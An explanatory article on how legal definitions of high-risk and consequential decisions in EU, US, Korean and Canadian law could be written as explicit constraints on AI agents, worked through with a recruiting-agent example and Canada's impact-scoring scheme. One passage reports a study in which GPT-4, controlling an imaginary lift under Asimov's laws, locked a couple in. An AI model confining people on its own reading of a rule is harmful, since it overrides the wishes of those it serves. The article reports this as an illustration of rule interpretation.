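# Whether legal definitions of high-risk decisions can be written as explicit constraints in AI systems

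## What it means to turn a legal definition into a constraint

Laws on artificial intelligence and automated decisions single out certain decisions about people, typically in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing, and attach duties to them, such as keeping records or putting a human in charge. Two terms recur in these laws. A *high-risk system*, the term in the European Union's AI Act, is an AI system that a law places in the most heavily regulated class it still permits, usually because of the system's intended use. A *consequential decision*, which some laws call a "significant decision", is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing them a job, a loan or a benefit.

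Lawmakers wrote these definitions for human readers, and a lawyer can spend a week on one before giving an opinion. In that week, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails or editing a database) may take thousands of steps, some of which may fall under the definition. For the agent to stop before such a step, somebody has to put the definition into a form that software can check. Whether the wording allows this is partly a legal question and partly an old problem in the philosophy of language.

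Two features that *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) describes in office tasks that resist automation help explain why the law singles out high-risk decisions, though the paper is not about legislation. One is irreversibility. A judge can publish a sentence with a few keystrokes, but the consequences then spread through institutions and cannot be undone. The other is that society wants a particular human to answer for the outcome, even when the computation is trivial. Irreversibility alone would include too much. Li's own example of it is a $500 million trade executed with one keystroke, which is not the kind of decision that rules on hiring and credit are meant to address. Those rules add a third element, a person who is affected by the decision and usually has little say in it.

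### A recruiting agent

Suppose a company advertises two posts, payroll clerk and warehouse supervisor, and receives 600 applications. Its recruiting agent extracts data from each application (name, dates of employment, qualifications) into a table and sorts the applications by post. It then ranks the applicants for each post and sends a rejection to everyone below a certain rank.

The rejections look clearly consequential because the applicants did not get the job they asked for. The ranking also looks consequential if the recruiter reads only the top thirty applications, but much less so if she reads all 600 whatever their order. Extracting and sorting can matter too, even though they look like filing, because an agent that misreads the expiry date on a forklift licence may put an applicant out of the running before any ranking starts. Appearances are therefore a poor guide to which of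 the four actions a given law covers, and the answer depends on the text of that law.

### Constraints and learned tendencies

The company could try to keep this agent within the law by training or instructing it to leave consequential decisions to people, though the agent might not always do so. Or it could put a check between the agent and the mail server, so that a rejection goes out only if the file contains a named recruiter's approval. This check is a *constraint*, an explicit condition that an AI system tests and that forbids, permits or holds back an action.

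Training instead changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so gives it a tendency to answer in one way rather than another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. People write a list of principles. A copy of the model criticises the model's answers in the light of a randomly drawn principle, and the model revises them. Later, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgments become the reward signal for further training. The paper points out that the method has no explicit step for checking whether a principle applies to the situation. That is a serious gap for a legal definition, because its purpose is to settle whether the law applies.

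Putting the rule into a model's instructions does not remove the difficulty, because the model still interprets the rule through its own opaque sense of the words. Caputo (2024) notes this in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, drawing on earlier work by Kundu and colleagues. In one example, Caputo and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus, and when a couple wanted to go to the lobby, the model locked them in. When told that time had passed, it let them out because further confinement might do more harm than good. One dialogue with an old model can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the same short rules can support opposite actions.

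When a constraint blocks an action, it can leave a record of the condition that was not met. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives a worked example in which the rules, an agent's proposal, the refusal and the log are separate machine-readable objects. In recruiting, the agent would propose rejecting applicant 212, the check would block the rejection message because no recruiter had approved it, and the log would keep both the proposal and the refusal, so an auditor could later find which condition blocked the message. Ghoroghi presents the encoding only as an illustration, and its field names are placeholders for a constraint language that has yet to be developed.

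An explicit constraint can still require interpretation. It is easy to check whether a file contains a recruiter's approval, but deciding whether a message "seriously affects the applicant" takes judgment. If the company has a second language model decide, the check depends on how that model interprets the phrase.

### From statute to action

Between the words of a statute and a held-back email lie four steps.

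1. Somebody splits the legal text into separate conditions.
2. Somebody writes those conditions as a formal rule. Its building blocks are *predicates*, yes-or-no conditions such as "this system profiles a person" (that is, evaluates personal aspects of someone by automated processing of their data).
3. A person or a program applies the rule to the facts of a case, and so gives each predicate its yes or no.
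4. The result permits the action, blocks it or escalates it. *Escalation* means holding the action back and passing it to a human who has the authority to decide.

A traffic law is a convenient place to watch the steps at work. Section 1180 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, in the New York State Senate's *Basic rule and maximum limits* (2016), has a subdivision (a) against driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" under the conditions. Subdivision (b) then sets a maximum of 55 miles per hour, except as provided in a later subdivision (g), except where a special hazard requires a lower speed for compliance with (a), and except where another maximum is in force. Split into conditions and written formally, with the arrow meaning "holds if", subdivision (b) comes out roughly like this:

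```
breaks_maximum(driver) ←  speed(driver) > 55
                          and not exception_g(driver)
                          and not special_hazard(driver)
                          and not other_maximum(driver)
```

The three lines with "not" make this a *defeasible rule*, which holds unless an exception applies. An exception may have exceptions of its own. For a driver doing 62 on a dry, open road with no other limit, the facts are easy to collect and the rule gives a definite answer.

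The answer is much less firm in fog. The predicate `special_hazard` is shorthand for a hazard that requires a lower speed *for compliance with subdivision (a)*, which requires reasonable and prudent driving. The section's most precise rule therefore depends on its vaguest phrase. Formalising the text has not removed that phrase, but it helps by showing exactly where somebody will have to use judgment.

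The fourth step involves a choice, because a definition of a high-risk system or a consequential decision determines only whether certain duties apply. The agent's next action depends on the duty and on the company's own policy. If the duty is human review, the obvious response is to hold the rejection for a recruiter. If it is record-keeping, the agent might write the record and carry on.

### Rules, standards and unclear words

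The two subdivisions of the New York law also show the difference between what lawyers call rules and standards. "Over 18" is a rule because a date of birth and a calendar decide the matter, while "reasonable" is a standard because somebody has to judge what it requires in the circumstances. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore typically cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

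A constraint on an agent must be defined before the agent acts, since its purpose is to stop the action. A programmer who encodes "reasonable" as a number therefore replaces the legal standard with her own, perhaps sensible, rule where the legislature decided against writing one.

Rules are also made of words, and a word can be unclear in more than one way. The simplest is *ambiguity*, where a word has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean either someone's offspring or a young person. A forty-year-old man is a child only in the first sense. The speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which sense she meant.

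A term is *vague* when it has borderline cases, in which competent users cannot settle whether it applies. "Child", in the sense of a young person, is vague because there is no particular day on which someone stops being one. Stating what one means by the word does not settle the borderline cases of its ordinary use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen has departed from ordinary usage for a special purpose. Legislatures do this routinely and have the authority to.

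Vagueness differs from missing information, though the two are easy to confuse. A doorman who cannot tell whether a customer is seventeen or nineteen is missing information, and he needs to see an identity card. He could know that a customer is sixteen and still be unable to say whether she is a child in the everyday sense, because that question has no settled answer. An agent should look for more data in the first case, but doing so in the second would waste time.

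*Open texture*, an idea the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945, is the possibility that any general term, however well defined, will meet an unforeseen case that its definition does not settle. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) illustrates this with the word "mother", an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. People used the word without difficulty while the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the pregnancy and (adoption aside) the woman who raised the child were the same person. Once technology could separate these roles, the established use of the word did not determine which woman it meant. Waismann wrote that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

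Writers on law and AI do not use these terms consistently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed the term "open texture" and applied it to law in general. His best-known example, from a 1958 article quoted on Harvard's *legal theory* page, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is in the settled core of "vehicle", while bicycles and roller skates are in what Hart called the penumbra. Bicycles in a park are foreseeable, so his usage covers ordinary vagueness as well as unforeseen cases.

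These distinctions still matter because each problem needs a different fix. Whoever splits the text into conditions can deal with an ambiguous word by choosing one reading. For a vague word, they need to set a cutoff or have borderline cases escalated. No amount of drafting can fully resolve open texture, so the constraint needs a way to hand over cases its writer never imagined.

### Three questions that are easily confused

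Disputes about whether law can become code tend to mix several questions together. One is whether a definition can be written formally. It nearly always can, if that only means putting it into symbols. For example, "A decision is consequential if it concerns employment and has serious effects" can be formalized with `serious_effects` as a predicate, but doing so doesn't clarify which effects count as serious.

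*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that even for a test such as proportionality, software could verify the structure of the reasoning by checking whether it addresses every required factor, in the right order, with valid deductive steps between them. Such a check would catch an assessment that skipped a factor, but not one that discussed every factor and weighed them badly. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), however, holds that terms like "reasonable" and "fair" cannot be broken down into well-defined factors. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, since a structural check needs a list of factors, which some legal tests provide but the word "fair" alone does not.

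Another approach is to sort laws by field. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places tax, financial regulation, data protection and the operation of machines among the areas that suit executable code, and constitutional interpretation among those that do not. This seems too coarse. Driving presumably counts as operating a machine, yet the New York speed law contains both a numerical limit and a "reasonable and prudent" standard within just two subdivisions.

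A formal rule can reproduce a legal definition accurately and still give the wrong answer in an actual case. In *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* entry, a man had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because the law existed partly to protect road surfaces, which the iron wheels were liable to damage. A formal rule with the predicates `vehicle`, `on_road` and `pneumatic_tyres` would have transcribed the offence faithfully, but it would not have helped decide this case, because the only dispute was whether the coop counted as a `vehicle`. A programmer who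 had defined that predicate from the dictionary might well have reached the same result as the magistrates.

The agent must also be able to apply the definition while it works, and even a perfectly clear definition may be impossible to apply at that point because the facts are missing. Suppose a law covers a ranking only if the ranking determines whose application a human reads. The wording is fairly clear, and a court could decide the case afterwards from the recruiter's records. But if the agent ranks the applicants on Monday and the recruiter opens the files on Thursday, the deciding fact does not exist when the agent acts. Conversely, a constraint can be easy to apply but match the definition poorly. Blocking every outgoing message that contains the word "unfortunately" would stop many rejections, but also unrelated messages, such as a note about a broken lift at the interview venue.

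## How laws list the decisions they regulate

Under some laws, how a recruiter reads applicants' files after an AI system ranks them can affect whether the law covers the ranking. In the EU, it matters very little. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement is irrelevant to whether a system's purpose appears on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In Colorado, coverage depends on how much the system's output counted in the decision, so how the recruiter reads the files may determine whether the law applies.

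Legal definitions of high-risk decisions share a structure of up to five parts: the area of life, the person affected, the kind of effect, the degree of machine influence, and the exceptions. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions signed in May 2026, has all five. The area of life must be one of seven "covered domains": education, employment, residential property, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The person affected is a "consumer", which includes employees and job applicants. The effect must concern access, eligibility, selection or compensation in a covered domain, and a separate clause covers prices and other terms. The machine's output must "materially influence" the decision. The law lists nine groups of exceptions, including routine scheduling and fraud prevention.

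Written as a rule, with one slot to a line, the law looks roughly like this:

```
covered(decision) ←  domain(decision) is on the list of seven
                     and consumer(person_affected)
                     and affects_access_or_terms(decision)
                     and materially_influenced(decision)
                     and not exception(decision)
```

The fourth line is an *influence test*, the part of a definition that sets how much a machine's output must influence a decision before the law applies.

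Five other texts define their scope differently. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, issued under its Consumer Privacy Act, apply to "significant decisions". Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office sets rules for the US federal government on "high-impact AI", a term that South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses.

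| Law | Area of life | Person affected | Kind of effect | Machine influence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Eight areas, with specific uses under each | Natural persons, in several entries | Mostly none stated, because the listed use stands in for it | None for the listed use | The filter, for systems with narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for profiling |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any | Anyone whose personal data the decision uses | Legal effects, or effects that are similarly significant | The decision rests "solely" on automated processing | Necessity for a contract, an authorising law, explicit consent |
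| Colorado SB 26-189 | Seven domains | Consumers, including employees and job applicants | Access, eligibility, selection, compensation, and some prices and terms | "Materially influence" | Nine groups of activities, plus a list of excluded technologies |
| California regulations | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment and contracting, health care | Consumers, including job applicants and contractors | Provision or denial | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Advertising |
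| US memorandum M-25-21 | Civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, credit and similar goods, government services, health, safety, infrastructure, strategic assets | Individuals and organisations | Legal, material, binding or significant | "Principal basis" for the decision | Waivers, some pilot projects, national security systems |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Named areas such as energy, health care, hiring and loans, with more possible by decree | People in general | Significant effect on, or risk to, life, safety or basic rights | None in the definition | Defence and national security |

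None of the slots specifies who has to comply. M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, and Colorado has separate provisions for hospitals and some insurers. A company writing a constraint for its own agent usually knows which of these groups it belongs to, so it can determine this once.

### When the definitions apply

In December 2026 only three of the six apply to decisions about people.

| Law | Adopted or issued | Applies from |
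|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2016 | 25 May 2018 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2025 | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | 3 April 2025 | April 2026 for the minimum safeguards on high-impact AI |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| California regulations | 2025 | 1 January 2027 for the duties on automated decisions |
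| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | 2024, amended 2026 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for safety components and products under the legislation in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed both dates. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note from 3 December, still gives the postponed dates in the table. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised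 standard had appeared by then.

Dates are easy to encode, but the conditions attached to them may not be. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A program can compare a launch date with 2 December 2027 more easily than it can establish whether replacing the language model inside a recruiting agent is a significant design change.

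Colorado's start date raises a similar but smaller difficulty. The law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. If the agent ranks the applicants on 30 December and the recruiter rejects most of them on 4 January, the rejections seem to fall under the law even though the ranking came before that date. The law also requires a notice to consumers before the system influences a decision, so a company that waited until January to switch on its constraint might have missed the time to give that notice.

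### Closed lists and evaluative words

The area of life is the easiest part of a definition to encode. Colorado, California and the EU all have closed lists, and a company can easily tell that its recruiting agent works in employment. According to the European Commission's draft, the list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and only a delegated act, a formal amendment by the Commission, can change it. The Act also provides for a yearly review of the list, so the encoded version needs a date and somebody to keep it current. The GDPR has no such list, so a programmer encoding its Article 22 has no set of areas to check against.

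Even a closed list has categories with borderline cases. Annex III covers systems for the recruitment or selection of people, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The Commission reads those three activities as examples, so other recruitment activities can also fall within the category. The draft tries to clarify what counts as recruitment by giving specific cases. It excludes advertising that presents the employer as a pleasant place to work without offering a vacancy. It also excludes a tool that helps a candidate tailor her own CV, because she uses it outside the employer's control. A tool that screens CVs for an apprenticeship is covered, although an apprenticeship is partly education.

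Software that writes job descriptions can be either high-risk or exempt. If a human recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the software only puts them into prose, the Commission would exempt it under the filter, which covers narrow and preparatory tasks. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, the Commission would class it as high-risk, because they influence who gets the job. A predicate called `writes_job_descriptions` would treat these two systems the same, so the programmer also needs to know where the qualifications came from.

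Whether a decision affects the kind of person the law covers is also usually a yes-or-no question. Several entries in Annex III apply only to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. The draft counts sole traders as natural persons in relation to their business. Yet in its example of a system that scores the credit of a small business's owner, where the business is not a legal entity, the system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. These passages are consistent only if the answer for the same person can depend on the type of data used. An encoded rule would therefore need to record both whom the score was about and what data it used.

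Colorado's definition of a "consumer" depends on location. It can include a job applicant who lives in the state or anyone whom a business there evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. For a warehouse supervisor job, the applicant's address and the warehouse's location are nearly always enough to tell whether the definition covers the applicant. The answer is less clear for a payroll clerk who would work from home in Kansas for an office in Denver. Her job may not be an opportunity "in Colorado", and more data about her would not settle the question.

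The definitions use the most evaluative words when describing the kind of effect a decision must have. The GDPR requires effects that are legal or similarly significant, M-25-21 adds "material" and "binding", and South Korea's law requires a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights. California's definition is an exception because it depends on whether a decision results in the provision or denial of something on the list, which is easy to tell for a rejected job application.

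Colorado combines both approaches, so how easily the law can be encoded depends on what the agent is doing. Refusing an applicant falls under the clause on access and selection, which has no threshold of seriousness. Offering someone a loan at 9 per cent interest when others get 7 may fall under the clause on prices and terms, which applies only if the terms are "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" access. The law does not specify how many percentage points would meet that test. A recruiting agent can therefore go months without having to apply this vague clause, while a lending agent that sets interest rates has to apply it to nearly every customer.

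Annex III mostly doesn't specify what effect a system must have, because the EU legislature decided in advance which uses are serious enough and listed them. This is the main appeal of a list for anyone who wants to encode it. In the Commission's draft, however, borderline cases depend on effects. Under the draft, an advertising system that does no profiling is still high-risk if it "meaningfully conditions access to employment opportunities", and a system counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision-making.

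The same thing happens with the entry on managing staff, which covers decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship. The Commission adds a threshold of significance. Refusing a leave request or significantly changing regular working hours meets it, while allocating office space or moving a lunch break within a shift does not. A programmer could handle many decisions by storing these cases in a table, but the table would not show whether an agent makes a significant change when it moves somebody's start time from 8:00 to 8:45 for a month.

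### Exceptions

The exceptions include some of the most and least precise wording in these laws. Colorado's law excludes fourteen kinds of technology, including calculators, firewalls, spell-checking and web hosting. A company can quickly check its software against that list. The law also exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

The exception for low-stakes and routine activities covers scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage and communication of decisions, but only when they "do not materially influence" eligibility, selection, pricing and the like. These activities sound like labels that a program could attach to an action, but the label alone would not be enough to apply the exception. A programmer who exempts everything labelled "scheduling" would exempt an agent that offers some candidates an interview slot only after the post is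 filled.

A neighbouring exception, for advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation, has no such condition, so the meaning of "search" matters. The word presumably refers to services like web search engines, but a recruiting agent that looks through professional networking sites for suitable candidates is also searching. The Commission treats that kind of recruiting as high-risk. Colorado's text does not expressly settle whether the exception covers it, and the state's attorney general can issue clarifying rules.

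Another Colorado exception refers back to the definition it belongs to. A narrow procedural task is not a consequential decision if it produces no prediction or inference about a consumer and does not materially influence a consequential decision. A lawyer reads the last phrase as meaning some *other* decision, later in the process. A program might not. Suppose it takes a narrow task that produces no inference, and tests the task's influence on itself. With the conditions that are already met left out, the rules shrink to two lines:

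```
consequential(task) ←  not exempt(task)
exempt(task)        ←  not consequential(task)
```

The rules make a task consequential if it is not exempt, and exempt if it is not consequential, so either answer satisfies them and they give no reason to prefer one. Once somebody has noticed the problem, it is simple to fix by giving the influenced decision its own variable. Extracting data from an application is then exempt unless it materially influences the later decision to reject the applicant, as it might in the case of the misread forklift licence.

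Exceptions also differ in their effects. Colorado's exceptions remove an activity from the definition, so the duties attached to consequential decisions do not apply. The GDPR's exceptions permit an automated decision that Article 22 would otherwise prohibit, but if the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. An agent that treated every exception as a full exemption from the law would omit those safeguards.

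### The same act under different lists

Suppose the company's agent also turns down a freelance bookkeeper. The EU's recruitment entry covers this, since the European Commission counts freelancers, independent professionals and platform workers among the people whose access to work Annex III protects. California's regulations name independent contracting alongside employment. Colorado's covered domain includes only work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", so it excludes the refusal of a genuine contractor.

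This comparison is less clear than it sounds because companies and workers regularly dispute whether a "contractor" is really an employee, and the words "may create" could bring a doubtful case back under Colorado's law. Under the EU draft, a system that evaluates bids in response to a call for proposals is not high-risk unless in practice it selects or excludes the self-employed person instead of the proposal. That distinction is difficult to apply to a one-woman bookkeeping business, where it is hard to reject the proposal without rejecting the bookkeeper.

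The laws conflict on job advertisements. Annex III lists targeted job advertisements as an example of a high-risk use because, according to the Commission, targeting determines who learns about a vacancy. Colorado and California exempt advertising. If the recruiting agent had also placed the company's advertisements on social media and chosen the audience by age and education, the same campaign would be high-risk in Lyon but exempt in Denver.

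The lists differ in other areas. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's comparison of Colorado and California, notes that Colorado covers insurance and essential government benefits while California covers neither. The EU covers public benefits but limits its insurance entry to life and health insurance, so of the three, only Colorado's list covers the price of a car insurance policy. Policing is a separate area in Annex III but is not among Colorado's seven domains.

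Colorado's earlier AI act covered legal services, but the state replaced that act before it took effect. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) points out that the new law's list omits them. In the EU, whether a legal tool counts as high-risk depends on whom it helps. Annex III covers systems that assist judicial authorities or are used in alternative dispute resolution. A system that researches case law for a judge can therefore be high-risk, but Annex III has no corresponding entry for a chatbot that explains the same cases to a tenant facing eviction.

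A company that operates in several places might still prefer one rule for its agent. If the rule held back every action that any of the laws covers, the agent in Denver would wait for a human before refusing a freelancer or placing an advertisement, which Colorado's law does not require. If the rule held back only the actions that all the laws cover, the agent in Lyon would refuse freelancers without human review, even though the law there covers that decision.

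The wide rule is often tolerable if the only result is that a recruiter takes an extra look. It works less well for duties to tell people about their rights. Colorado requires a company to explain, within thirty days of an adverse outcome, what part the system played and what the person can do about it. A rejected applicant in Lyon would gain nothing from a letter about her rights under Colorado law, and might think those rights apply to her.

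A better design keeps one rule for each law and adds a predicate for where each law applies. The inputs are mostly ordinary data, such as the applicant's address, the place of work and the places where the company does business. This takes more work than a single rule, and somebody has to maintain each list separately, but it avoids treating "high-risk", "consequential", "significant" and "high-impact" as synonyms.

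### Classifying systems and classifying decisions

The EU AI Act differs from the American state laws in a more basic way because it classifies systems rather than decisions. A system's class depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as shown by the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. The provider, normally the company that develops the system, must assess this before selling the system or putting it into service. According to the European Commission, "it is not necessary for the AI system to be actually in use".

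The main legal question for the recruiting agent, whether its use is high-risk, is therefore answered before the first of the 600 applications arrives. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as a standard example of a high-risk use. The Act does not classify each rejection separately, so the agent can use one stored classification for every applicant and action, without working out whether rejecting applicant 212 is high-risk.

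Dividing the agent into four smaller ones for extracting, sorting, ranking and sending would not help either. A tool that only organises CVs in a database could use the exemption on its own. But the Commission assesses linked components as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, and the draft expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A function stays eligible for the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

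Under Colorado's law, each of the same four actions needs its own assessment. Extracting data will usually fall under the exception for data-processing tasks, as long as the extracted data doesn't itself disqualify an applicant. Sorting applications by post looks like administrative routing, at least if the applicants chose the post themselves. Ranking is different because the law lists it as one of the ways a system can affect an outcome.

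The legal status of the rejection email depends on whether a human has already made the decision. If a recruiter has decided, sending the email is "communication of decisions", one of the routine activities that the law exempts. If nobody has decided and the agent rejects everyone below rank thirty, the email puts into effect a decision that the system made. The text could be identical in both cases, so a constraint has to check whether a human decision came before the email, not just inspect what the email says.

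A legal definition that covers one decision at a time suits an agent's constraint well, because the constraint also applies to one decision at a time. Article 22 of the GDPR works this way, since it concerns an individual decision about an individual person. However, the agent needs the facts again for each action, whereas under the AI Act one careful assessment can cover thousands of actions.

The two approaches overlap. Some of the duties Colorado places on developers depend on how they marketed or configured a system, which is close to the EU's approach. The EU's entry on managing staff refers to "decisions", which the Commission interprets to include omissions, such as a failure to promote someone.

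A check that runs before each action does not catch omissions. Suppose an agent that manages leave requests takes no action on one of them. The check never runs, and the employee does not get her holiday. To catch this, the company would need a different kind of rule, such as one that alerts a manager when a request has been open for five days.

### General-purpose systems

Classifying a system by its purpose is fairly simple when it is sold as recruiting software, but much harder when it is a general office assistant that can both write sales letters and rank job applicants. The assistant's provider may never have mentioned recruitment.

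Under its draft, the European Commission would treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system as high-risk, if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This holds in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

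There is a good argument for the Commission's reading, because without it a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by keeping its brochures vague. The argument against it is that the Act's definition refers to the use that the provider *specifies*. "Helps with any office task" does not specify recruitment in any ordinary sense, yet the Commission's reading could make an assistant high-risk even if no customer ever used it for that. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, when Legal 500 published its account.

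Colorado's law takes the opposite default and covers a technology only when somebody uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. A general assistant with vague marketing material is therefore not covered until somebody uses it that way. The law also exempts systems that converse with consumers in natural language, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. ZwillGen expects this exemption to apply to most general-purpose chatbots.

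An agent could not test either set of conditions while it works. Someone has to compare the manual, the contract and the advertisements to determine whether a provider's documents *consistently* exclude recruitment, and the answer can change when the provider redesigns its website. The agent can store that person's conclusion about whether recruitment is within its purpose as a fact about itself.

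That stored fact can matter for the customer too. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of a provider. An employer could do this simply by writing instructions that turn its office assistant into a recruiting agent. A constraint that makes the assistant refuse to rank job applicants would keep the employer from taking on those duties by accident. It would also help enforce the provider's exclusion of recruitment. However, the Commission wants any limitation to be consistent across all of a provider's materials, so an advertisement showing the same assistant drawing up a shortlist would undermine the exclusion.

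## Definitions that compute a risk level

Canada's federal government classifies automated decisions by adding up points. A department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it lets software make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The total score places the system on one of four levels, each with its own duties. Coverage hardly depends on how much the software influences the decision, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. The scheme is the closest current regulation comes to a definition of risk that a program can run, though it binds federal bodies and not private employers.

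### From answers to a level

The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers have fixed weights. The Government of Canada's open-source prototype includes the weight in the answer's name, so `item1-3` is worth three points. The points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169.

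| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation answers, on matters such as consultation, audit trails and privacy, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of them gets 15 per cent off its raw score:

```
current = raw           if mitigation < 0.80 × 77
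current = 0.85 × raw    otherwise
share   = current / 169
```

Since 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full deduction.

The share determines the level, which determines the duties. The duties in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024.

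| Level | Share of maximum | Peer review | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

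From Level II, the department must also tell people in plain language that it uses an automated system. Staff training courses become compulsory at Level III.

For an agent, the boundary between Levels II and III matters most, because from Level III it must leave every final decision to a human. The software has to round scores that fall between 50 and 51 per cent, but the published bands don't specify how. A score of 86 out of 169, for example, is 50.9 per cent, which gives Level III if rounded to the nearest whole number and Level II if rounded down.

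### A hiring tool near the boundary

The Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and has also had to answer it. Its human resources staff planned to pilot software from Knockri that interviews job candidates and scores their answers. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*, the interviews are audio-based and the pilot covered administrative and executive posts. The staff estimated that interviewing 400 candidates in person would take more than 400 hours.

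The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot give a raw score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 28, which is Level I. The deduction is therefore 15 per cent of the raw score, since subtracting 4.95 from 33 leaves 28.05, while subtracting 15 points would have left 18.

The pilot came close to Level II. A May 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. If those maxima applied to the pilot, as the dates suggest, it needed 36.8 mitigation points to qualify for the deduction and had 37. The deduction lowered its risk score from 33 points, or 26 per cent of the maximum, to 22 per cent. With one mitigation point fewer, the pilot would have been at Level II, and the Secretariat would have had to commission a peer review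 and notify the candidates.

Reading the deduction as fifteen points would not have changed the pilot's level, but it could change the level of other systems. The next table uses the current maximum of 169 and assumes enough mitigation points to qualify for the deduction.

| Raw score | Less 15 per cent | Less 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 46.75 (28%), Level II | 40 (24%), Level I |
| 100 | 85 (50%), Level II | 85 (50%), Level II |
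| 145 | 123.25 (73%), Level III | 130 (77%), Level IV |

The two readings give the same result at a raw score of 100, which is almost exactly the boundary between Level II and Level III. A programmer who misread the deduction would therefore get some peer review and approval requirements wrong, but would still apply the correct rule about who makes the final decision.

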